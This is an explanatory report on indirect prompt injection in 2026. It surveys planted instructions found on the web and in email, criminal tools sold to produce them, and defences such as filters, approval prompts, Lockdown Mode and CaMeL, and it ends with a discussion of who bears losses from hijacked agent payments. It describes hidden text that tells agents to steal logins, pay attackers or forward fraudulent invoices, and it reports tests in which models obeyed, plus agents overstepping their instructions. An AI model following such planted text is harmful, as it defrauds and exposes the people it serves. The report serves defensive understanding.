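The Instagram takeovers probably had thousands of victims, but researchers carried out most of the other attacks described so far, usually on their own accounts. In 2026 several companies and academics searched the public web and email for text that other people had planted. Their findings are easy to overstate, because a web page with an instruction to steal data shows only that somebody wrote the instruction. It takes separate evidence to show that the author had a particular victim in mind, that any chatbot obeyed, or that anyone lost anything.

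### Two searches of the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Software first picked out pages with phrases typical of prompt injection. Google then used Gemini to classify the purpose of each suspicious passage and assess whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results. Google needed these extra steps because most of the first matches came from research papers and articles about prompt injection.

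Many of the real examples were pranks, such as an instruction to tweet like a bird. Some site owners asked chatbots to add useful context to their summaries. Others wanted chatbots to promote their business, as the companies with "Summarize with AI" buttons did. Still others tried to keep AI agents away, including with a page that lured agents to a second page that never finished loading.

A small number of pages were designed to steal data. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes instructions to collect login details and email them to a given address. Other pages contained instructions for the AI to delete every file on the user's computer, which Google thought was unlikely to work. Google also thought one of the data-theft pages looked like an experiment by the site's owner. It did not find significant numbers of attacks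 using the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

Google found 32 percent more malicious cases in the February 2026 snapshot than in the November 2025 one. It did not publish the counts, so the increase could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, because it skips pages that require a login or whose owners ask crawlers to stay away. This is a serious gap, since strangers can easily post text on social media for other people's chatbots to read. Google planned a separate study of social media.

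Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and their colleagues published counts of planted instructions in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for nearly 4,000 suspicious phrases. They added 3,346 matches from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected servers. About half of all the matches were harmless text, such as tutorials. That left some 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages.

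About 70 percent of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments in its code. Others were hidden in different ways, such as in text that matched the colour of the background. In total, visitors couldn't see 87 percent of the instructions.

Hidden text can come from people who aren't criminals. In the Common Crawl data, the sites' own operators wrote 81 percent of the instructions, and people posting in forums or comments wrote only 2 percent. So attacks through a stranger's comment, like Brave's attack on Comet, barely appear in these figures, but the archive misses many of the places where strangers comment.

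The researchers also sorted the instructions by purpose. An instruction could have more than one.

| Purpose | Instructions | Typical request to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | Produce random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | Do not reuse personal details or train on the text |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | Include a telltale word when filling in a form |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Do some unrelated task |
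| Promotion | 1,521 | Treat the page as the authoritative source |
| Data theft | 13 | Reveal the operator's instructions or a secret |

In nine of the 13 data-theft cases, the attackers asked only for the chatbot's own instructions, the kind of information Kevin Liu got from Bing Chat in 2023. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but its main targets were programs that copy websites' content. A site owner who tries to make such a program produce random numbers may only want to stop it from copying the site.

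The researchers tested 100 of the instructions by having 13 models summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four forms, from plain text to the server's full response, for a total of 5,200 tests. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 tests (1.6 percent). Small models given plain text followed it most often, in 8 percent of tests. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden, so the model has less evidence that the passage is suspect.

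The rates were lower for the fuller forms partly because the pages were often too long for the model to produce a usable summary. In six tests, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway. These tests did not measure harm. Most of the instructions would only have spoiled a summary, and the models had no tools to do anything else.

### One page in 100,000

About one page in 100,000 contained a planted instruction (11,700 of 1.2 billion). The rate for Common Crawl alone, one page in 124,000, is a fairer figure because the researchers had asked Censys and Shodan specifically for suspicious pages. At that rate, a chatbot that opened 20 random pages a day would come across a planted instruction about once in 17 years, and the instruction would probably not be an attempt to steal anything.

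The true number is higher, because the search could miss unfamiliar wording, languages other than English and text inside images. A site can also show planted text only to AI agents, so Common Crawl's software receives a page without it. But even if the researchers missed 99 of every 100 cases, only about one page in 1,000 would contain a planted instruction.

This average is a poor guide to the risk for a person whom an attacker has chosen. If a criminal emails planted text to a company's finance department, the number of clean pages on the web does not affect the chance that the department's assistant will receive it. An attacker can also push a page up the search results for a question that agents are likely to look up. Ordinary browsing also differs from a random sample of pages. Planted instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, although even in that group rates were higher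 on shopping and job-listing sites.

The risk also depends on what the chatbot can do. Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint considers a chatbot that can only summarise "low-risk", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. He was more worried about agents that can send email or make payments.

### Pages that ask agents for money

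Some pages target those agents. In the same week as Google's report, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described planted instructions that Forcepoint had found on live websites. One gave the full details of a PayPal payment, with directions for an agent able to pay. Another steered agents towards a donation link, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. A third seemed to be a harmless test, perhaps to find out which AI systems would respond.

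Forcepoint found the same wording on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools, which may be right for the payment pages. But Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the instructions in their data, most of which had nothing to do with fraud. Site owners evidently copy from one another too. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

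In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page advertising "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained hidden text meant to persuade an AI ad checker that the advert had already passed review. The victims would have been shoppers, whether or not they used a chatbot.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes this as the first real "bypass" of an AI ad review. Unit 42 had found a real scam page and a real attempt, but the article says it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on an ad checker in use. The article also argues that prompt injection on the web is "no longer merely theoretical", which is true of the attempts.

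*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises two campaigns that the security company Zscaler described in July. In both, the attackers manipulated search results so that agents would be more likely to find their pages.

The first page imitated the documentation for programming software. It told coding agents that they could fix an error only by buying a $3 licence, payable to the attacker in cryptocurrency. The site tried to cheat human programmers in the same way. A user may have allowed an agent to make purchases that small without asking. The second site posed as DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text told agents that it was the authoritative DeBank site.

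Zscaler then sent its own agent to the sites, running it on 26 models in a closed test environment. Four of the models, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, made the payment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but no model did when it could compare the site with the real one. The pages were real attempts, but Mascellino mentions no agent that paid outside Zscaler's tests.

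### Tools for sale

Criminals have also started selling prompt injection tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month.

The examples resemble attacks that researchers had already published. One tool put instructions in a meeting agenda, telling the assistant to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instructions. Like the invitations in the Gemini tests, the meeting appeared in the victim's calendar before the victim accepted it. Another tool produced an ordinary-looking confidentiality agreement with a hidden command to send out spreadsheets. A scan with many antivirus products found nothing wrong with the file.

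Proofpoint, which sells email security, saw the advertisements and samples of the tools' output. It called the techniques experimental and doubted that an agent would process the command in the PDF, because of where the seller had put it. The advertisements show that the sellers expect customers, but not that the tools work or that anyone has bought them. In November, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) noted that Proofpoint had not established that criminals were widely using these attacks.

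### Emails written for two readers

Most of the planted text that security companies find in email is meant for their own products. Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime Security described the usual form in May 2026. The sender of a phishing email adds a hidden block of innocent text so that an AI filter judges the message harmless. One such email contained copy from an Adidas newsletter, and another had a passage from a romance novel website.

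Sublime calls this indirect prompt injection, although the hidden text gives the model no instruction. It is closer to the planted false data that Choi and colleagues studied. Sublime Security's product page, *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, uses "direct" for attacks on email agents and "indirect" for attempts to mislead filters, so the company's figures are hard to compare with anyone else's. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that attempts to fool security tools made up almost all the prompt injection Sublime saw. Wescott told IT Brew that he had found a few dozen different cases in one week, but added, "We did not see it work".

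Microsoft (2026) searched email for hidden instructions to AI systems by looking for characters that don't appear on the screen. An early version of the search also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After Microsoft refined the search, the number of matches jumped on 9 February 2026. These messages were phishing about money, and the senders were using the invisible characters to get past ordinary filters rather than to instruct AI systems.

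By October, companies were reporting emails with text aimed at the recipient's AI assistant. Mascellino reported that a phishing email analysed by Barracuda looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector address, which helped it get through the filters. The email was meant to get the recipient to open a password-protected attachment that would steal login details or install malicious software. If the recipient overlooked the email, hidden text was meant to make the assistant describe it as urgent.

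Another real example from Barracuda was an invoice email. Hidden text in the email instructed the assistant to include in its summary a false task to change a supplier's bank details, so that an employee might wire money to the attacker. Barracuda did not disclose how many people received the phishing email, and Mascellino's report describes no case in which an assistant or an employee did what the attackers wanted.

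*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the most carefully aimed attempt, which Sublime observed on 22 October. The emails demanded payment of invoices for about $88,000, supposedly from a North American cybersecurity company. They went mostly to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts, and appeared to come from the company's chief executive or a co-founder. A fake earlier conversation made the request look established, and a 10 percent discount that was about to expire added pressure.

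In the hidden text, the attacker told any AI agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its invoice to an address for the same company's accounts department. Nothing would leave the company at this stage, but the staff who pay invoices might then receive a false one from their own financial controller, which is more convincing than a stranger's email. The attacker seems to have researched each company to write the address.

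When Sublime tested the email on several models, some ignored the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent lists no model that forwarded the email and reports no company that paid.

### The dispute over whether the danger is overstated

The argument that the danger is overstated starts with how common ordinary fraud is. Microsoft detected 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, according to Paubox, or about 92 million a day. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes a single invoice scam, which Microsoft found in August, of more than a million emails, each seeking nearly $50,000. The scam used fake executives and forged conversations, much like Sublime's case, but the report mentions no hidden message to an AI agent. The gap between Microsoft's figures and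 Wescott's few dozen cases a week is enormous, though they are not directly comparable, because each of Wescott's cases may represent many emails and Sublime sees much less mail than Microsoft.

Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Bertiger and Wescott say that attacks on email agents are mostly demonstrations, and they expect few real ones until such agents become normal. They estimate that the kind of injection that makes headlines accounts for under 1 percent of what they see.

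This argument is more credible because it comes from companies that sell protection and could profit from alarm. Sublime had a smaller commercial reason to make it, since it sells an AI filter and the attacks it called common targeted AI filters.

The opposing view is that this form of crime is in its early months and growing. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more skilled, because a hijacked agent can now do more for an attacker and criminals can use their own agents to produce attacks cheaply. The attempts have also become more specific. Most of the pages Google found addressed any AI that read them, but the invoice fraud in October named the accounts department of a particular company. Five months earlier, Bertiger and Wescott had written that such attacks were mostly demonstrations. If criminals can already rent tools for $150 a month, they don't need to know how to write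 the hidden text themselves.

The evidence of growth is weaker than the argument for expecting it. Google reported an increase over one winter but didn't publish the number it started from. Khodayari and colleagues found that 66 percent of the affected pages they could trace already had a planted instruction a year earlier, which suggests that much of this text is old. They traced only pages that still had an instruction in October 2025, so we can't tell from their figures whether the total was rising. Companies are also searching harder, and a company with a new detector will find things it would previously have missed. Sublime published an announcement about stopping prompt injection in email the day before it observed the invoice fraud.

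One view is mostly about how many attacks there are now and the other about where they are heading, so the two conflict less than they seem to. The sceptics have the better evidence on the number of attacks in 2026. An office worker was far more likely to receive ordinary phishing than a message written for an assistant, although the financial controllers in October received both in one email. How fast the problem grows probably depends on how many companies let agents forward mail and pay invoices, since criminals can see this too.

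Neither the security companies nor the chatbot developers know how many attacks succeed. The security companies examine planted text before or as it reaches a victim, and they rarely see how the victim's chatbot responds. Unit 42 says defenders have limited visibility of which attacks succeed, so it ranks attacks by what the attacker wanted. Victims may not notice a theft either. The developers are better placed to find out because they hold records of what their chatbots did, but Google's study covered web pages and Microsoft's covered incoming email, rather than these records.

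## 2026: protections for users and employers, and what they cost

Protections against prompt injection work in four ways. The model may ignore the planted text, a filter may catch it, the user may refuse the resulting action, or ordinary software may limit what the chatbot can reach. Most large products combine several of these. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google uses all four in Workspace, the suite that includes Gmail and Google Docs. Gavish doesn't regard prompt injection as a problem that a company can "solve" and move on from.

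### Training and filters

Google's testers and automated attack software look for new ways to plant instructions, and the company pays outside researchers who report them. Staff reproduce each attack and add it to a catalogue, and a program generates variations on it. Google uses these variations to train Gemini to ignore planted commands and carry on with the user's task, and to retrain the separate filters that look for attacks. To measure whether a change helps, Google runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with and without it.

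Users don't have to do anything for these protections to work, and they keep every feature. Their weakness is that both the model and the filters learn from known attacks. Gavish writes that training has lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemini, but gives no figures. New attacks got past every model in the Gray Swan competition and past a detector in the OpenClaw tests.

David C is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He warns companies about products whose sellers claim to "stop" prompt injection, and prefers sellers who understand how their product reduces it.

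A strict filter can also block harmless messages, such as a security newsletter that quotes an attack. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a milder approach in the company's programming agent. When the filter flags a web page or file, it passes the text to the model with a warning. A false alarm does little harm, but a real attack still reaches the model, which has to heed the warning.

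### Approval prompts

Many agents pause before a risky step and ask the user to approve it. In principle this works well against prompt injection if users read the requests, because they know what they asked for and can refuse anything else. The best data on whether people read them comes from Claude Code, which can ask programmers for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier figure was 93 percent.

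Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

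The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to stop asking by default. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had equally little at stake at the start. Outside the experiment, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude submits for approval. They may read a plan more carefully than the fiftieth command, or they may disagree with plans more often.

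Reading the request carefully helps little if the user sees only the chatbot's own description of the action, because a hijacked chatbot may describe it falsely, as the programming agents did in the tests by Choi and colleagues. Ordinary software should write the request instead and show the action's actual details, such as the recipient's full address, the attachment or the amount of money.

Accurate details will not expose every attack. In the October 2026 invoice fraud, a financial controller might have seen nothing odd in a request to forward an email to the company's own accounts department.

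Anthropic's alternative is "auto mode", in which a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions. This checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic wanted it to "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". The checker blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the experiment. In October 2026 the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, although the published figures cover only Claude Code.

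In an earlier test, the checker's fast first stage blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions. Adding a second stage, which reasons about whatever the first has blocked, reduced this to 0.4 percent but raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent. The 17 percent figure rests on only 52 cases, in which Claude had exceeded its instructions without any attacker. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems in use.

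### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts the features an attacker could use to send data out, even when nobody has noticed an attack. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 for organisations such as large companies, universities and healthcare providers. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the mode is meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and is "not necessary for most users". In June the company began offering it to personal accounts, including free ones.

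The table shows the main restrictions, as OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the company's help page, described them at the start of December 2026.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | How an attacker could otherwise use it |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, so results may be old or missing | Make ChatGPT open an address that contains private text |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web | Put private text in an image's address |
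| Deep Research and agent mode | Off | Send data out or act in the user's accounts during a long task |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No access to the network | Make the code send data out |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but users can still upload them | Request a file from an address that contains private text |
| Connected apps on personal and small business accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections | Read private data, then post or send it |

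Lockdown Mode targets the third of Willison's conditions for data theft, a way to send information out. Willison (2026) wrote that it "looks really good" to him. The mode disables features, and a cleverly worded prompt can't turn them back on. But the need for such a mode implies that OpenAI can't rule out these thefts when all of ChatGPT's features are on.

The mode removes many of the features that make it useful to connect a chatbot to the outside world. ChatGPT can't prepare a Deep Research report, make a booking in agent mode or reliably find this morning's news. Its personal finance feature and shopping agents are also unavailable. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat, which is more convenient but leaves that chat with only the ordinary protections.

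#### What it leaves open

Even in Lockdown Mode, planted text can still reach ChatGPT through a stored web page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. The mode also leaves memory on, so it may do nothing to prevent a false memory, which could affect later chats after the user has turned the mode off. It does not restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode and that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026.

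On employer-managed accounts, protection depends heavily on the administrator, because Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every connected app. OpenAI advises against allowing any app the employer doesn't trust, or letting even a trusted app make changes that an outsider might see. For example, a chatbot that can't send email could still leak a salary by writing it into a document shared with a supplier. Letting the chatbot only read from a trusted app is less risky, but it still gives the chatbot access to private data, which may then leak another way.

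OpenAI now describes the danger more cautiously. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access* reported that when the mode reached personal accounts, its help page stated that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk". By December, the page's answer to the same question called it "a known security risk".

#### "Elevated Risk" labels

In February OpenAI also introduced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for some features in ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser, which it has since discontinued. In Codex, for instance, programmers see the label on the screen where they can give the agent internet access, along with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate.

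The label doesn't change the feature, so it protects only people who then avoid the feature or use it more carefully. OpenAI plans to remove a label once its defences have reduced the risk enough for general use. It has not published a threshold, such as a maximum attack success rate, so users can't check that decision.

### Limits built into the design

Lockdown Mode switches whole features off. An operator can instead keep the features and restrict what the chatbot may do after it has read a stranger's text. David C recommends that a model have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger can send an office worker an email but can't search the worker's mailbox, so a model shouldn't be able to search the mailbox while it reads the stranger's email.

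Applied strictly, this rule prevents an assistant from reading a customer's request for a meeting and then checking the calendar. The operator could have one model read the email and another, which never sees it, check the calendar. But planted instructions can pass from one model to the other in ordinary text, as they did in Gemini and ChatGPT. The first model should therefore be able to pass on only something narrow, such as a date.

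Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) illustrates the company's rule with an imaginary Email-Bot. The bot reads messages from anyone, searches the existing inbox and sends replies, so it has all three properties that Meta does not want an unsupervised agent to combine. Its operator could limit it to trusted senders, but then it would ignore new customers and be of little use. The operator could instead have the user approve each reply, but this works only as long as the user keeps reading the requests. The rule also applies to one session at a time, while a false memory planted in one session can influence the next.

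#### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, allows an agent to use untrusted data without letting that data choose its actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the client whose address is in some meeting notes, and an attacker has tampered with the notes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the parts of the system, which would handle this request as follows:

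1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program: open the notes, find the client's address, send the report there.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the address. A planted command to forward the whole mailbox has no effect, because the program contains no such step.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before sending the report, it checks whether the rules allow that report to go to an address taken from the notes.

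The last step matters because the attacker could replace the client's address with their own without adding any command. The software can then block the email or ask the user.

Debenedetti and colleagues measured how CaMeL affects an agent's performance in the original paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). On AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs such as handling email and booking travel, an agent with CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an agent without protection. That is about one fewer task for every twelve the unprotected agent completed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs, so the 2025 figure may already overstate it.

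That figure doesn't include all the drawbacks. Somebody has to write the rules about which data may go where, and overly strict rules will interrupt the user with more approval requests. The design also works poorly when the task is in the untrusted text, as when a manager writes "please deal with the points in this email", because the planning model can't plan for points it hasn't seen. An attacker can also still trick the second model into returning a false summary.

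#### What products use

Google has adopted part of this idea in Chrome. Its browser agent reads web pages to decide what to do next, so planted text can mislead it. Google added a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, based partly on CaMeL. According to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*, this model is isolated from the untrusted content and compares each proposed action with the user's goal. If it rejects the action, the agent has to make a new plan or hand control back to the user. Each task also has a list of sites the agent may only read and a list of those it may change.

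Google Cloud describes the same checker in auto browse, the Chrome feature that carries out tasks on websites. The checker is a language model and can misjudge an action, so it doesn't offer the guarantee that CaMeL's fixed rules provide for the data flows they cover. The lists of sites come closer to such a guarantee. An agent allowed to make changes only on a shop's website can't send messages from the user's WhatsApp account, even if the checker makes a mistake.

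In Workspace, Google's fixed rules require confirmation for some actions, clean up web addresses and limit which tools Gemini can use together. Such a limit could prevent Gemini from opening a window after reading a calendar invitation. Google can change these rules through simple settings, so it can respond to a new attack faster than by retraining a model.

### The stranger's email under each protection

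Suppose the stranger's email to the office worker contains instructions for the chatbot to find the password resets and forward them. The protections would change the outcome in different ways.

| Protection | What changes | What the stranger may still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Better-trained model | The chatbot usually ignores the order | Success with another attempt, or with false facts instead of an order |
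| Filter | The email may never reach the model, or may arrive with a warning | Success with wording the filter misses |
| Approval before sending | The worker can refuse to forward the resets | A false summary, or a careless click |
| Lockdown Mode, personal account | Live access to the mailbox is restricted, so the chatbot may be unable to summarise the morning's mail | A wrong answer, through a file the worker uploads |
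| Lockdown Mode, employer allows only reading mail | The chatbot can write the summary but can't forward anything | A false summary |
| Only the stranger's privileges | The model that reads the email can't search the mailbox or send mail | A false summary of that email |
| CaMeL | The plan is to fetch and summarise the mail, with no step for forwarding it | A false summary |

The fixed limits at the bottom of the table prevent the theft more reliably than training or filters, but they don't make the summary trustworthy. If the chatbot read each email separately, as the privilege rule encourages, it would be harder for the stranger's text to hide the genuine fraud warning in the bank's email.

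### What each party can do

#### Individuals

- Disconnect accounts the chatbot doesn't need, because an attacker can use only the access it has. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) gives this advice after describing a Check Point test in which ChatGPT passed mail from a connected Gmail account to another ChatGPT user. That route has since closed.
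- Choose ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting for connected apps, and check the recipient or amount before approving. One unexpected request is easier to catch than one among fifty.
- Turn on Lockdown Mode before discussing medical, legal or financial papers, when a leak would do more harm than losing live web access.
- Avoid pasting prompts from strangers or using their shared chats and custom GPTs while private accounts are connected. A pasted prompt arrives as the user's own message, which the model trusts more than a web page.
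- Open the original email before acting on a summary that mentions a payment, a password or an urgent warning, since none of the protections guarantees an accurate summary.

#### Employers

- Decide which actions each agent may take, as well as which accounts it may enter. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login doesn't establish which actions are authorised.
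- Keep the agent that reads outside mail separate from any agent that can pay invoices or send files, so that one planted email can't do both jobs.
- Reserve approval requests for actions that are hard to undo, because staff who see dozens a day will stop reading them.
- Confirm new bank details by ringing a number already on file. This catches the fraud whether the false invoice fooled the employee or the chatbot.
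- Record what the agent reads and which tools it tries to use. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it works.

#### Operators of customer chatbots

- Work out the worst that an attacker could do with direct control of the chatbot's tools. If the business can't tolerate the risk that remains after adding safeguards, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.
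- Put identity checks and refund limits in ordinary software, which a customer can't talk into making an exception. The missing address check in the Instagram takeovers shows why this matters.
- Give each chat access only to the records of the customer who has logged in. A successful attack by that customer then can't expose anybody else's.
- Test the whole product again whenever it gains a new tool or source of text, because a harmless flaw in a chatbot that only answers questions may become serious once it can change an account.

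## 2026: who bears the loss

A user links a debit card to an agent and asks it to renew a magazine subscription. One page the agent opens contains a hidden instruction, and the agent sends $400 to a stranger. Security companies found real pages of this kind in 2026. The attacker owes the money back, but the user may never learn who the attacker is, so in practice someone other than the attacker bears the loss.

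| Party | Why it might have to pay | Its best reply |
|---|---|---|
| User | Gave the agent the card and chose what to connect | Asked for a subscription and never saw the instruction |
| User's bank | Made the payment and can spread losses over many customers | Received valid credentials and couldn't tell that an attacker had misled the agent |
| Operator | Decided what the agent may do and when it must ask | Warned the user, and didn't build the model |
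| AI developer | Trained the model that followed the instruction | Nobody can yet build a model that always resists |
| Website owner | Hosted the instruction | A stranger may have posted it in a comment |
| Attacker | Committed the fraud | None, but is hard to find |

With a consumer product such as ChatGPT, the operator and the developer are the same company.

The US, the UK and the EU all have detailed rules on payments that an account holder did not authorise. But legislators wrote them with human payers and thieves in mind, and it is hard to say how some of the key words apply to a hijacked agent. The trade magazine Digital Transactions describes a similar case and concludes that "no established framework" divides the loss between the customer, the agent and the bank, which is too strong if taken literally. Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer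 protection* (2026) reports that the US congressman Bill Foster also worried in June 2026 about a lack of legal certainty when an agent's payment goes wrong.

### US rules: who started the payment

Regulation E covers debit cards and most other electronic transfers from American consumers' accounts. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, sets three conditions for an unauthorised transfer:

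- A person other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
- The consumer received no benefit from it.

If the transfer meets all three conditions and the consumer reports it in time, the bank has to refund most of the money. The consumer typically loses at most $50 on credit cards, which have separate rules, and up to $500 on other transfers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

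There is an important exception when the consumer gave someone the card or login details. If a relative or co-worker has permission to use the card and spends more than agreed, the consumer is "fully liable" until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the American law firm Goodwin, applies the same reasoning to AI. It describes the question of whether the user or the bank bears the loss as "largely settled", because customers who share their login details, even with software, generally have to accept the resulting payments.

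That argument is convincing when an agent makes a bad choice, such as Goodwin's example of choosing a flight connection too short to clear customs, but less so when a criminal has interfered, because who bears the loss then depends on who "initiated" the payment.

The bank could argue that the agent's provider initiated the payment. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human or an organisation, so the software does not qualify, but the company that runs it does, and the user gave that company the card. On this reading, the user loses the full $400. The bank could also argue that the agent is the user's own tool, so the user initiated the payment.

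The user could argue that the attacker initiated the payment. The attacker is a person, had no authority, and gave the user nothing in return. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* supports this argument with a similar case, in which a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and pays with its mobile wallet. The bureau classes that payment as unauthorised, even though the consumer set up the wallet and entered the card details.

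The user's reading seems fairer, because the exception for relatives and co-workers concerns people the consumer chose to trust, and nobody chose to trust the attacker. But the comparison with the phone isn't perfect, since the hacker operates the wallet directly, while a web page's author only gets an agent to pay. The bureau's answers date from 2021 and don't mention AI agents, so a bank could defend either reading.

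If the payment does count as unauthorised, the law limits the user's liability. Under the bureau's guidance, a consumer's negligence can't raise their liability above those limits, and a contract can't take these rights away. A user who ignored a warning about prompt injection would still get the refund.

US credit card law defines authority more broadly, to include authority that a person only appears to have. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But cardholders can also dispute a purchase they did not accept or that was not delivered as agreed. This could help someone whose agent had a tablet sent to a stranger's address, as in Zenity's test of Atlas. The shop would then usually bear the loss, although it had no part in the attack.

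Businesses have much less protection. Under the commercial code that all 50 states have adopted, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss from a payment nobody authorised. A company whose agent paid one of the false invoices sent to financial controllers in October 2026 would therefore probably have no claim against its bank.

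### UK and EU rules: what the user agreed to

Under the EU's current payment services directive, *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (EUR-Lex, 2015), a payment is unauthorised if the payer didn't consent to it. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If a thief used a stolen card, the customer may have to pay up to €50, or the whole loss if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank must prove that the customer was at fault, and a record showing that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough. The UK has kept similar rules since leaving the EU.

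Coyle (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, explains that a British customer usually consents to a payment by entering a PIN or using a fingerprint, even if an AI system chose the goods and filled in the details. If a hijacked agent prepares the $400 payment and the user approves it with a fingerprint, the payment probably counts as authorised. A user who doesn't read the approval prompt carefully can therefore miss the chance to stop the attack and also lose the refund.

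British banks must also reimburse many customers whom a fraudster has tricked into authorising a bank transfer. Coyle points out that this scheme assumes the fraudster deceived a human. If the fraudster deceived only the agent, the payment may be legally authorised even though the customer never made a decision about it, and neither set of protections clearly applies.

Many users will not approve each payment. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend up to £100 a month without specifically authorising any transaction. Another firm, Osborne Clarke, expects disputes in the EU to depend on whether the user authorised the payee, the amount and the timing, and whether anyone can prove it. The user in the subscription example never agreed to pay a stranger, which favours a refund. The bank's best argument would be that the user had agreed in advance to let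 the agent choose the payee.

EU law already has a way to pass such a loss on. Regulated companies called payment initiation services start payments from a customer's bank account, but must not change the amount or the payee. If one of them is responsible for an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer and then recovers the money from that company. Another law firm, Ashurst, asks whether an agent's provider will need authorisation as such a service once agents pay directly from bank accounts. If so, the customer could get the money back without suing an AI company.

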